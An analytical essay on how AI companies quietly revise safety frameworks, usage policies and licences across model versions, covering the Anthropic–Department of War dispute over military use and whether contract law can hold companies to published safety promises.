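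Google DeepMind made its threshold for models that speed up AI research less specific, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 2.0 of its safety framework described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". If a later model doubled the pace of research, readers would no longer have a figure or a baseline period to compare it with.

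Anthropic's pause commitment had also begun to soften earlier than its public explanation suggests. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, let the company adopt interim measures instead of pausing if it judged that they gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classifies this as a silent weakening. Until February 2026, Anthropic still promised to pause training in some cases, so the change was partial, but it covered the first model that would need ASL-3 safeguards.

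### Marked-up versions and replaced files

A redline is a copy of the new text that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions. Because a reader can see every change in these five, Zhu gives them a silent revision rate of zero by definition and leaves them out of the pooled figures.

To test the assumption, Zhu traced the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 in full and found 61 commitments and five material changes. The redline marked all five changes, but Anthropic's two written summaries of the revision, considered without the redline, omitted two of them by the strict measure.

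A redline marks a corrected date in the same way as a weaker duty, so readers still have to assess each change themselves. Anthropic did not publicly state whether two of those five changes strengthened or weakened its commitments. It also didn't publish a redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it is stronger or weaker, so that readers can check the list against the text.

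Companies sometimes change a framework's text without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced in this way. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a new link. The only two material edits were to Meta's framework, which Meta published as version 1.1 in February 2025 and had replaced under the same number by 28 March. Meta deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models the framework covered, so it no longer applied to a model that only equalled the most advanced ones. The Seoul commitments use the phrase "match or exceed" to include such models. Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model from enabling "a catastrophic outcome" to enabling "a threat scenario".

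The changelog of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document that the company wrote for legal purposes, covers four versions. Anthropic had withdrawn the first three when Zhu looked for them, so readers couldn't check the reported changes.

### Limits of the figures

Zhu wrote the rules for classifying changes and settled the disputed cases, and no other person classified the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass and did all the independent checks, which is a little awkward because Anthropic's own policy accounts for 165 of the 392 changes. That policy's combined strict rate, 62 per cent, is close to the average, which gives no sign of favouritism, but a check by people would be more convincing.

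Two further Claude models reclassified a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed well with Zhu's results on whether a change was material, but poorly on whether the company had announced it. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two models scored 0.94 and 1.00 on materiality but only 0.59 and 0.60 on announcement, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff treats as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

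Most of the disagreements were about whether a change was announced or partly announced, which had only a small effect on the strict rate. On the same sample, the two models produced strict rates of 52 and 55 per cent, compared with Zhu's 58. The lenient rate depended more on Zhu's own decisions. When Zhu reread the disputed cases and moved many of them from silent to partly announced, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent. The finding that companies fail to identify about two thirds of their changes is therefore more stable than the finding that they omit 30 per cent entirely.

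Both rates also depend on what is counted. Zhu repeated the count using sections of a framework instead of individual commitments, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. The strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

There is also no comparison group, so the strict rate of 64 per cent, though it sounds high, might be normal for company policies of any kind. Open Terms Archive's *Study* (2026), a preliminary project on how large internet platforms disclose changes to their terms, could eventually help provide a comparison. It starts from the observation that platforms often give users little or no notice.

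It is not clear from the figures why companies leave changes out. People who write a changelog tend to describe a revision by theme and may overlook individual commitments that changed under each theme. That would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. Organisations may also describe what they add more readily than what they loosen. Zhu does not infer intent even from that pattern, because the people writing a changelog may simply be keen on the new measures.

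California's legal duty to explain changes, which took effect in January 2026, has not obviously helped so far. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before that date and 67 per cent for the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had.

### OpenAI's fine-tuned versions

The best-known complaint about an incomplete changelog predates Zhu's study and concerns OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that the company no longer had to test fine-tuned versions of its models. On X he accused it of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Fortune (2025). He added that he was happy overall to see the framework updated, and that OpenAI was not strictly required to update it.

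The two texts largely support him. In 2023 OpenAI promised to evaluate both ordinary versions of a model and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". To test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, for instance, the company would first train a copy to be as good as possible at that task. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. Fine-tuning appears only as an example of what the company should do "if the weights will be released".

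In the sixth item of the 2025 change log, OpenAI wrote that it was providing more detail on these testing methods and would consider a range of techniques to approximate what a determined attacker could achieve. It did not mention that fine-tuned testing was no longer a general requirement. Under Zhu's rules, this change would probably count as partly announced, because the item identifies the topic but gives the impression that the testing became more thorough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers at the time not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete. Zhu later found that the log clearly identified 18 of 42 material changes.

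OpenAI justifies the new rule in the framework by saying that it wants its tests to match the access attackers are likely to have, and someone who can only send questions to a model can't retrain it. This is a fair argument for testing some models less heavily, but it doesn't cover someone who steals the weights and can then train the model on anything. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI left the new rule out of the change log.

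A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, contends that OpenAI had always ignored its old promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. If so, the revision barely changed how the company tested its next models. It did change what critics could accuse the company of, because launching a model without those tests violated the framework in March 2025 but no longer did in May.

The same revision added the footnote that normally exempts fine-tuned versions of an already cleared model from further safety measures. This is a separate change, because the 2023 promise was about how to test a new model. The footnote is missing from the change log, and Zhu classifies it as a silent weakening.

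In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Unless the next change log is more complete, readers will have to compare the old and new versions to learn which promises apply to the models after Astra.

### xAI and Google DeepMind

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the versions and see which scores fell.

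In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it said only that it "may" give approved outside teams unredacted copies of its publications and "may notify" law enforcement in such cases.

Google DeepMind made similar changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0. In version 2.0, it promised that the safety case for a model, the argument that its risks are acceptable, "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can no longer tell which body is responsible for a decision about a new Gemini model. Zhu found 17 weakened commitments in the same revision. By the strict measure, Google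 DeepMind's announcement identified none of them.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company might simplify its public text while making its internal practice stricter, or might have learned that an earlier promise was a poor one. But they object that without a changelog and reasons, outsiders can't distinguish such cases from a plain retreat. They contrast both companies with Anthropic, which explained at length why it had dropped its pause commitment, the most important change in version 3.0. By Zhu's strict measure, though, Anthropic left 58 of the 86 material changes in that version unidentified.

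xAI has since removed the numerical limit on dishonesty that it had declined to apply to Grok Code Fast 1. In June 2026, as Zhu records, xAI replaced the number with a general statement that it applies criteria for acceptable risk. It published no account of the revision. Someone who remembers the limit might expect the next Grok model to meet it, and could learn otherwise only by reading the new framework against the old one.

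### Watching for edits

The Midas Project does some of this reading for the public through Watchtower, an online dashboard. Gallagher writes that it tracks both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them, and Zhu describes it as a log of edits that includes unannounced ones. Watchtower also publishes analyses of individual cases, such as the disputes over GPT-5.3-Codex and Deep Think. Because the Midas Project campaigns on these issues, its verdicts on violations need more caution than its record of what changed. Watchtower doesn't calculate how often changes go unannounced or test whether weakenings go unannounced more often. Zhu's study was the first to do so.

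Detecting an unannounced edit requires an earlier copy of the document, because a company's website may show only the current one. Zhu took many of the older texts from the Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of web pages, and computed a hash for each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any edit changes it. If two files have the same version number but different hashes, their contents differ, and a line-by-line comparison shows where.

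Open Terms Archive runs a collection that automatically checks 56 sets of terms from 12 generative AI services twice a day. Checks that frequent would probably have caught Meta's deletion of "match or" within hours, but a person would still have had to notice that the two words determined which models the framework covered.

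## Usage rules, licences and restricted releases across versions

Safety frameworks mostly apply to models or their abilities, so each new model raises the question of whether the framework covers it. Usage policies mostly apply to a service, which can stay the same while the company replaces the model behind it. ChatGPT users, for example, are under the same rules just before and just after OpenAI switches to a new model.

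### Rules for a service

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, set rules for the use of "OpenAI services" as a whole. Users who break them may lose access to the company's systems. OpenAI can exempt a partner from some rules, but the exemption applies "only to the approved partner, use, and conditions". Unless those conditions specify a particular model, the partner can continue the same use with a much stronger one.

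Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who "submits inputs to Anthropic's products or services", including people who do so through another company's app. If Anthropic bans someone for misusing Opus 4.5, that person may not open a new account to use a later model, and other customers may not give them access. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of a contract that also covers other products and services the company "may offer", so customers don't need a new contract for each model.

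Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) covers generative AI in the Google products and services that "refer to this policy". It therefore applies to a new Gemini model as soon as Google adds the model to an app that already refers to the policy, but it applies to a new product only if Google includes a reference there too.

All three policies apply to a successor model without anyone having to measure its abilities or decide whether it counts as new, so a dispute like the one over Gemini 3 Deep Think is unlikely. But because the rules aren't tied to a particular model, a single edit changes them for every model.

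In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each changed their usage rules within days of releasing a new model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its current usage policy took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, a few days before its new rules took effect. In both cases, the new rules also applied to every older model on the same services.

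Some customers keep the old rules for longer. OpenAI said in its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) that existing agreements continue to apply, including any permissions they expressly grant. Anthropic promises in its terms for schools that material changes to the usage policy won't apply during the customer's current order term. A school could therefore switch to a new Claude model partway through that term and still be under the rules it agreed to. Whether customers can enforce such terms depends on contract law.

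### Licences for downloaded weights

A company that lets people download a model's weights relies on the licence that comes with them to enforce its rules, because it can't do so by closing an account. Meta, for example, released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, each with its own licence and acceptable use policy.

| Term | Llama 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the licence covers | Llama 3 models and documentation | Llama 4 models and documentation |
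| Using the model's output to improve other language models | Forbidden, except for Llama 3 and models derived from it | Allowed, but a model distributed to others must have a name beginning with "Llama" |
| People and companies based in the European Union | No special rule | No licence for multimodal models |
| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users | Must ask Meta for a licence, based on their users when Llama 3 came out | Must ask Meta for a licence, based on their users when Llama 4 came out |

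The new terms had a looser rule on outputs, which Meta had already relaxed in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, but were stricter in Europe. The European exclusion covered every Llama 4 model Meta released, because all of them were multimodal, meaning they handle images as well as text. A company based in Paris could build a product on Llama 3 but had no licence to build one on Llama 4, although it could use products that others had built with it.

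The limit of 700 million monthly users did not change between Llama 3 and Llama 4, but it can affect the same company differently because it applies to the number of users at each version's release. A company with 600 million monthly users when Llama 3 came out and 800 million when Llama 4 did could use Llama 3 under the standard licence, however large it later became, but would need Meta's permission to use Llama 4.

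Llama 3's terms still apply to Llama 3 after the release of Llama 4, because the licence has no end date and Meta may terminate it only if the user breaks its terms. However, the licence incorporates the acceptable use policy by its web address, and the policy refers readers to that address for the most recent copy, so Meta could argue that an edit there binds people who already have the weights.

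Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is clearer about its scope, which is a named collection of medical models and any models derived from them. Google reserves the right to update the policy "from time to time", but it would have trouble checking whether someone running a downloaded copy on their own computers had followed the update.

Permanent terms protect users if a company changes its mind, but they also make mistakes hard to correct. If Meta discovered a dangerous use of Llama 3 and banned it in the licence for a later generation, the ban wouldn't apply to the Llama 3 files people already had. Meta could also keep the next generation's weights private, in which case there would be no licence and customers would use the model under the rules of whatever service offered it.

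### One model under two names

Anthropic's two most capable products are the same underlying model with different access rules. Anyone with a suitable paid plan can use Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only organisations the company has vetted can use Mythos 5.2, mainly for cybersecurity and biological research.

Fable and Mythos differ in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when Fable's filters flag a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model usually answers instead. In most Claude applications, that model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Outside these areas, Fable and Mythos perform almost identically. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's filters intervened.

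The restriction therefore applies to a product, which combines the weights with a set of filters and a list of permitted customers. Anthropic can loosen it by changing the filters or the list, without training a new model or giving the old one a new version number. Soon after launching the first Fable model, for example, it adjusted the biology filters so they blocked fewer harmless requests.

The arrangement began with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that it would give the model to eleven partner organisations and more than 40 others so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It wrote that "we do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". The limit applied only to that model, and Anthropic aimed to let its users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale" once it had better safeguards.

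A reader could easily have taken the limit to be broader. In the system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's "large increase in capabilities", a reason that would apply equally to any later model with the same abilities. *Expanding Project Glasswing* added that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet created.

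Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had moved from considering all existing safeguards insufficient to releasing a model publicly. Anthropic had kept its word, since Fable 5 was a different model and the company had always described a general release as its goal. Fable 5 wasn't subject to the restriction on Mythos Preview, although the condition for lifting that restriction still applied to it.

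Anthropic itself decided that this condition had been met. It reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break the new filters in a bug bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. It also reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had made progress towards one in a brief round of testing. Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both products because of a US government export control directive. It restored access after the government lifted the controls.

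Later models followed the same pattern. In September, Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October, the company opened a programme with three levels of access to its advanced cyber capabilities. Each level includes its most capable models "and new models moving forward", so an organisation that has passed the vetting can expect access to the next model too. Anthropic has made no matching promise about how strictly it will limit everyone else's access.

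### A data rule for future models

In June, Anthropic did make one rule that expressly covered successor models. It would keep business customers' prompts and the model's answers for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of attack. The rule applied to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and "future models with similar or higher capability levels". Anthropic described it as a requirement for "all traffic" on models of this class.

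By November, the requirement applied only "by default", and Anthropic was preparing an alternative that runs automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers can keep using Fable 5.2 with no data retention. Eligible members of the cyber programme can do the same with Mythos 5.2 if they already had a no-retention arrangement.

The new system may detect attacks just as well, with more privacy for customers. In the meantime, Anthropic has no stored traffic from some customers to search for attacks spread over many requests. Detecting such attacks was one of the reasons it gave for the retention rule. The scope clause worked as intended, because the rule did apply to the later models, but Anthropic weakened the rule within five months.

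### Which models Claude's constitution covers

Anthropic also publishes a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it tries to train into the model. When it released a new version in January 2026, the company said that it had written the document for its "mainline, general-access" models and that some models trained for specialised uses did not fully fit it. The constitution does not specify a model version, so it automatically covers later general-access models.

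The constitution clearly covers Fable 5.2. On a literal reading, it did not cover Mythos Preview, because Anthropic never offered that model for general access, even though it was the company's most capable at the time. Mythos 5.2 is harder to classify because it is a restricted product built on the same model as a general-access one. If Anthropic trained that underlying model according to the constitution, the training shaped both products, even if the wording covers only one. A model trained separately for government customers would have no link to a general-access model, and outsiders would need Anthropic to tell them which parts of the constitution applied.

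### Three changes to the rules on military use

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the forbidden activities with a high risk of physical harm. On 10 January the company deleted that phrase but still forbade people to use its services to "develop or use weapons". In its changelog, OpenAI described the edit as making the policies "clearer" and giving "more service-specific guidance", but did not mention that it had ended a ban on military use.

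The change applied immediately to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released under the old ban, and every later model has come out under the narrower rule. In June 2025 the US defence department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The current policy explicitly allows for such work by permitting national security uses with OpenAI's "review and approval". The general ban on weapons development, procurement or use remains, worded as in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), but OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions.

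In its 2018 AI Principles, Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed these pledges on 4 February 2025. The new principles refer more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights.

Google's prohibited use policy, last revised in December 2024, also has no clause on weapons or military use, though it forbids users to facilitate violence or track others without their consent. Google described that revision, in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, as a simplification that introduced no new policies.

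Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Pro on 5 February 2025, a day after it removed the weapons pledge, and every later Gemini model has also come out without it. In December 2025, the defence department offered Gemini to its staff through a new platform, GenAI.mil. The old pledge might not have stopped this deployment, because the 2018 principles allowed military work in areas such as training and cybersecurity. The removal matters most for uses the pledge clearly ruled out, such as putting a future Gemini model in a weapon.

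In Anthropic's case, the Department of War demanded the change and the company refused. The department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's public policy forbids customers to use Claude for weapons development or "battlefield management", but lets the company agree different restrictions with government customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) already had such a clause.

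Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. In early March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

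OpenAI and Google could rewrite their rules alone because each company controlled the documents that contained them. Anthropic's two limits were in a contract, so the department needed Anthropic's agreement to remove them. The new term therefore did not apply to Anthropic's later models. Anthropic kept its limits but lost a major customer, and the department could still buy from suppliers that would accept its terms.

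Courts have since disagreed about the government's response. In August, a federal judge in California ruled against a parallel designation, which rested on a different legal rule. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". The government had also forbidden defence contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The judge's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim".

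In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, which allows the department to keep removing Claude from its systems.

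The majority's reasoning bears on successor models. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security functions. A developer can limit use through a contract, which the customer can negotiate, or by training the next model to refuse, which the customer may not discover until that model is in service. The court accepted that a customer could treat this power over later versions as a security risk, although outsiders might see it as a way to make a promise last.

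The September ruling may not be final, because Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

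## Whether contract law holds a company to a published promise

Anthropic could keep its limits on military use because they were in a signed contract, which the other side couldn't change alone. A safety framework is a document on a company's website, so anyone who wanted a court to hold the company to it for its next model would first have to show that it was a contract, or close enough to one.

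English and American courts would ask much the same questions: whether the company made an offer it meant to be bound by, what it got in return, and whether the person suing has a right to enforce the promise. They would also ask whether the promise was still in force when the new model was released and whether its wording covers that model. The most useful precedents come from much older industries.

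### A public promise that did bind

In the early 1890s a London company advertised an inhaled remedy called the "smoke ball" and promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using it three times a day for two weeks. Louisa Carlill used it as directed, caught influenza and sued for the money. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the English Court of Appeal ruled that the company had to pay.

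The company argued that its advertisement was a "mere puff". Puffery is vague or exaggerated praise that no sensible buyer would take as a promise, such as a claim to make the world's most trustworthy AI. Lord Justice Lindley rejected this defence because the company had also advertised that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. The company also argued that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. Lord Justice Bowen replied that it had made an offer to the world, which became a contract with anyone who met its conditions before the company withdrew it. Carlill accepted the offer by using the ball, and didn't have to tell the company that she accepted.

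The judges also found consideration, the thing of value that each side must normally give for a promise to bind. Carlill had gone to some trouble at the company's request, and public confidence in the ball would increase sales.

Many sentences in safety frameworks are too specific to count as puffery. xAI's old numerical limit on dishonesty, for example, is at least as precise as the smoke ball advertisement. But unlike the smoke ball company, AI companies don't ask readers of their frameworks to do anything, so a court would probably treat a framework as a statement of what the company currently intends to do. Phrases such as "living document" and "not hard commitments" support that reading.

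A bug bounty is much closer to the smoke ball case. If a company promises to pay anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, a researcher who finds one before the company withdraws the offer has a claim very like Carlill's. A researcher who finds one in a later model has that claim only if the bounty's rules cover that model.

### Something given in return

Customers pay AI companies mostly for access to a model. If their contract incorporates the safety framework, the payment supports the framework's promises too. If the framework is only on another page of the website, the company can argue that nobody paid for it. Anthropic's promise to schools about changes to its usage policy is stronger because it is a term of a paid contract.

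Employees also give something in return, by continuing to work. In California, they can accept an employer's policy this way, and it can then become part of their employment contract. The California Supreme Court explained in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000) that this depends on the facts, including whether staff reasonably understood the policy as a promise. The policies in these cases gave employees a benefit, such as job security or severance pay. A rule about testing models gives them nothing comparable, so an engineer would have trouble suing over a skipped test. An engineer fired for reporting the skipped test would have a better case if the company had promised not to punish such reports.

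A promise can bind a company even if the company got nothing for it. American courts call this promissory estoppel. Section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, gives the usual conditions: the company should reasonably have expected people to act on the promise, someone must have acted on it, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. The court may limit the remedy to what justice requires.

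Suppose a company promises in its safety framework that outside experts will test every new model. A hospital reads the promise and spends $300,000 building a records system on the company's current model, which the company then replaces with an untested one. The hospital would have to prove that it relied on the testing promise, not just on the model's quality or price. It would also have to show that this reliance was reasonable even though the company had warned in the framework that it might revise the document. If the hospital won, the court might award it the money it had wasted, but would be less likely to order the company to run the tests. Most people who read a safety framework haven't spent anything because of it, so they couldn't bring this kind of claim.

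### Who may sue

Most of the people whom safety frameworks are meant to protect are neither customers nor employees. Someone outside a contract can sometimes enforce it, but American courts generally require that the parties intended to benefit that person. Someone who only happens to gain from the contract is an "incidental" beneficiary and can't sue. In England, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. It also lets them enforce a term that purports to benefit them, unless the parties didn't intend them to be able to enforce it.

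If an AI company signed a contract with a cloud provider promising to follow its own safety framework, the whole public would benefit, but any one member of the public would have only a weak claim that the two companies intended the promise for them. The same problem applies to the pledges made to the White House and at Seoul, which are probably not contracts anyway, since the companies made them as voluntary commitments. Even under an actual government contract, American courts seldom let individuals sue over a company's promise to serve the public unless the contract provides for it.

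A contract could solve this problem by naming an outside testing organisation and giving it the right to enforce the testing clause. But the company would have to agree, and it has little reason to let an outsider sue it.

### Ending a promise that has no end date

A promise that a company may drop whenever it likes is illusory, which means it isn't legally a promise. Every AI company reserves the right to revise its safety framework, but that doesn't necessarily make the framework illusory, because the rule is less strict than it sounds, as *Asmus* shows.

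In 1986 the telephone company Pacific Bell adopted a policy of finding new posts for managers whose jobs it eliminated, and promised to maintain it "so long as there is no change that will materially affect" its business plan. In January 1990 it warned managers that the policy might not last. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end on 1 April 1992, because it wanted more flexibility to compete. Sixty former managers sued. The courts ruled against 52 because they had signed away their claims, which left eight.

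The eight managers argued that the promise would be illusory if Pacific Bell could end it on its own. The California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It accepted that a promise is unenforceable if the right to withdraw it is unlimited, but a promise can still bind if that right has limits, such as fairness and reasonable notice. Pacific Bell had to follow its policy while it was in force, and this had real value for the managers. The company could end a policy of indefinite duration after a reasonable time, on reasonable notice, and without interfering with vested benefits (those that employees had already earned, such as pensions). A federal appeals court then applied this answer in Pacific Bell's favour, according to a copy of its decision in *Asmus v. Pacific Bell*.

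If a court treated a safety framework as a contract and applied the same test, Anthropic's promise to pause would not have lasted forever. The promise had no end date, 29 months could well be a reasonable time, and it's hard to see what vested benefit anyone had earned under it.

The companies would have more trouble showing that they gave enough notice. Pacific Bell gave its managers at least five months, after an earlier warning. OpenAI published its rewritten framework one day before it released o3, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Opus 4. If a court required three months' notice, the old rules would have applied to both models, and the new rules only to models released later. At Anthropic's release pace at the time, a three-month notice period would keep the old rules in force for about one successor model.

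The judges disagreed most sharply about the words "so long as". A promise that lasts until some identifiable event has a definite duration, and the company can't end it early. The majority gave the example of an older contract that was to last until the "termination of the present war". It thought Pacific Bell's condition was too hard to measure to set a definite duration. Chief Justice George, in dissent, pointed out that Pacific Bell had never claimed the condition was too hard to measure, and had conceded that it had not occurred. The policy described the condition as a serious financial situation, not an "easy out". George objected that under the majority's rule a promise "would be only as good as the employer's desire to keep" it.

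Some AI promises do have an identifiable end. The White House commitments were to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights lasts at least as long as the company. If these promises were contracts, they would be harder to end early than Pacific Bell's was. People could still argue about whether a regulation covers "substantially the same issues", but the date a regulation takes effect is much easier to establish than a material change to a business plan.

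Other states are stricter with employers. Arizona's highest court ruled in 1999 that an employer can't change a binding handbook policy without the employees' agreement, even if the employer reserved the right to amend it in the handbook. The court was concerned that an employer could otherwise change the terms and dismiss someone under them the same day. An AI company that publishes a weaker rule and releases a model under it the same day is doing something similar. The outcome could therefore depend on which state's law applies, which companies usually choose in their contracts.

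### New terms that nobody mentioned

*Asmus* is about how a company may end a promise. In *Douglas v. USDC* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, considered a company that changed its terms without telling the customer.

Joe Douglas had a contract for long-distance telephone service with America Online. Talk America bought that business and posted a revised contract on its website that added charges and required disputes to go to private arbitration. Douglas paid automatically by credit card, so he had no reason to visit the site, and he used the service for four years without knowing about the change.

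The court ruled that the new terms did not bind Douglas if, as he claimed, nobody had told him about them. A revised contract is only an offer, and people can't accept an offer they don't know exists. Customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. The judges added that without notice Douglas would have had to compare "every word of the posted contract" with his old one. Zhu had to compare companies' safety frameworks in much the same way to find unannounced changes.

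This protects a customer whose contract includes the framework. The company can't rely on a weaker version it posted without telling the customer. But an email to all customers might be enough, because the court left open whether people accept new terms by continuing to use a service after proper notice. A customer could also have agreed in advance to changes made by posting. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Contract Amendment Without Notice*, found the opinion unclear on whether such an agreement would work.

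Together, the two cases give a rough answer for a company that rewrites its framework just before a release. Suppose a bank buys a year's access to a company's models from 1 January, under a contract that requires the company to follow its published safety framework. On 1 June the company removes a required test from the framework, and on 2 June it moves the bank to a new model that hasn't had that test.

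- If the company told the bank nothing, the bank can argue from Douglas that the old rule still applies.
- If the company sent an email on 1 June, the bank can argue from Asmus that one day is not reasonable notice, although Asmus was about employment and a court might not extend it to a sale of services.
- If the contract refers to the framework "as amended from time to time", the company will probably win, unless it acted in bad faith.

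Companies that draft their own standard terms will prefer the last of these, but a large customer may be able to insist on the framework as it stood on the day of signing.

### One clause, written three ways

A customer can have an enforceable promise and still lose because the words don't cover the new model. Suppose a company sells a model called Heron 3 and promises a customer that an independent laboratory will test it for dangerous abilities before the customer's staff use it. The contract could describe what the company must test in three ways:

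- **Named model:** "Heron 3".
- **Updated services:** "the services as updated from time to time", where "the services" means the online product through which the customer uses Heron 3.
- **Successor model:** "Heron 3 and any successor model". The contract defines a successor model as any model, under any name, that the company supplies for substantially the same uses as Heron 3 or an earlier successor. It doesn't matter whether the company made it by new training, further training, distillation or another method.

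A year later the company retires Heron 3 and supplies Wren, a smaller and cheaper model that it trained to imitate Heron 3. It has not had Wren tested.

| Wording | Wren replaces Heron 3 inside the same product | The company closes the old product and offers Wren in a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Named model | No test required | No test required |
| Updated services | Test required | Probably no test required |
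| Successor model | Test required | Test required if the customer uses Wren for the same work |

Under the first wording, the customer could argue that Wren is Heron 3 with a new name. That argument would work if the company had changed only the name, but it is weak because Wren has different weights and the company trained it separately.

The second wording has the advantage that nobody has to decide whether Wren is a new model. The promise covers Wren if it is part of the service, much as usage policies apply to everything a company offers. But the company controls what the service is, and it can close one product and open another with new terms for customers to accept. The wording is also vague about when the company must test. The company could say that it tested the service once and that an update doesn't require a second test. Adding "before each change of model" would settle that.

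The third wording defines a successor by what the model is for. A definition based on capability would be a poor choice here, since Wren might be slightly weaker than Heron 3 and so fall outside it. The words "substantially the same uses" leave some room for dispute, for example if Wren handles only half of the customer's tasks. The definition also includes successors of successors, so the company can't escape the commitment by releasing a minor model in between.

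None of these clauses would help if the contract also let the company amend any term by posting a notice, so the customer also needs a sentence forbidding changes to the testing clause without the customer's written consent.

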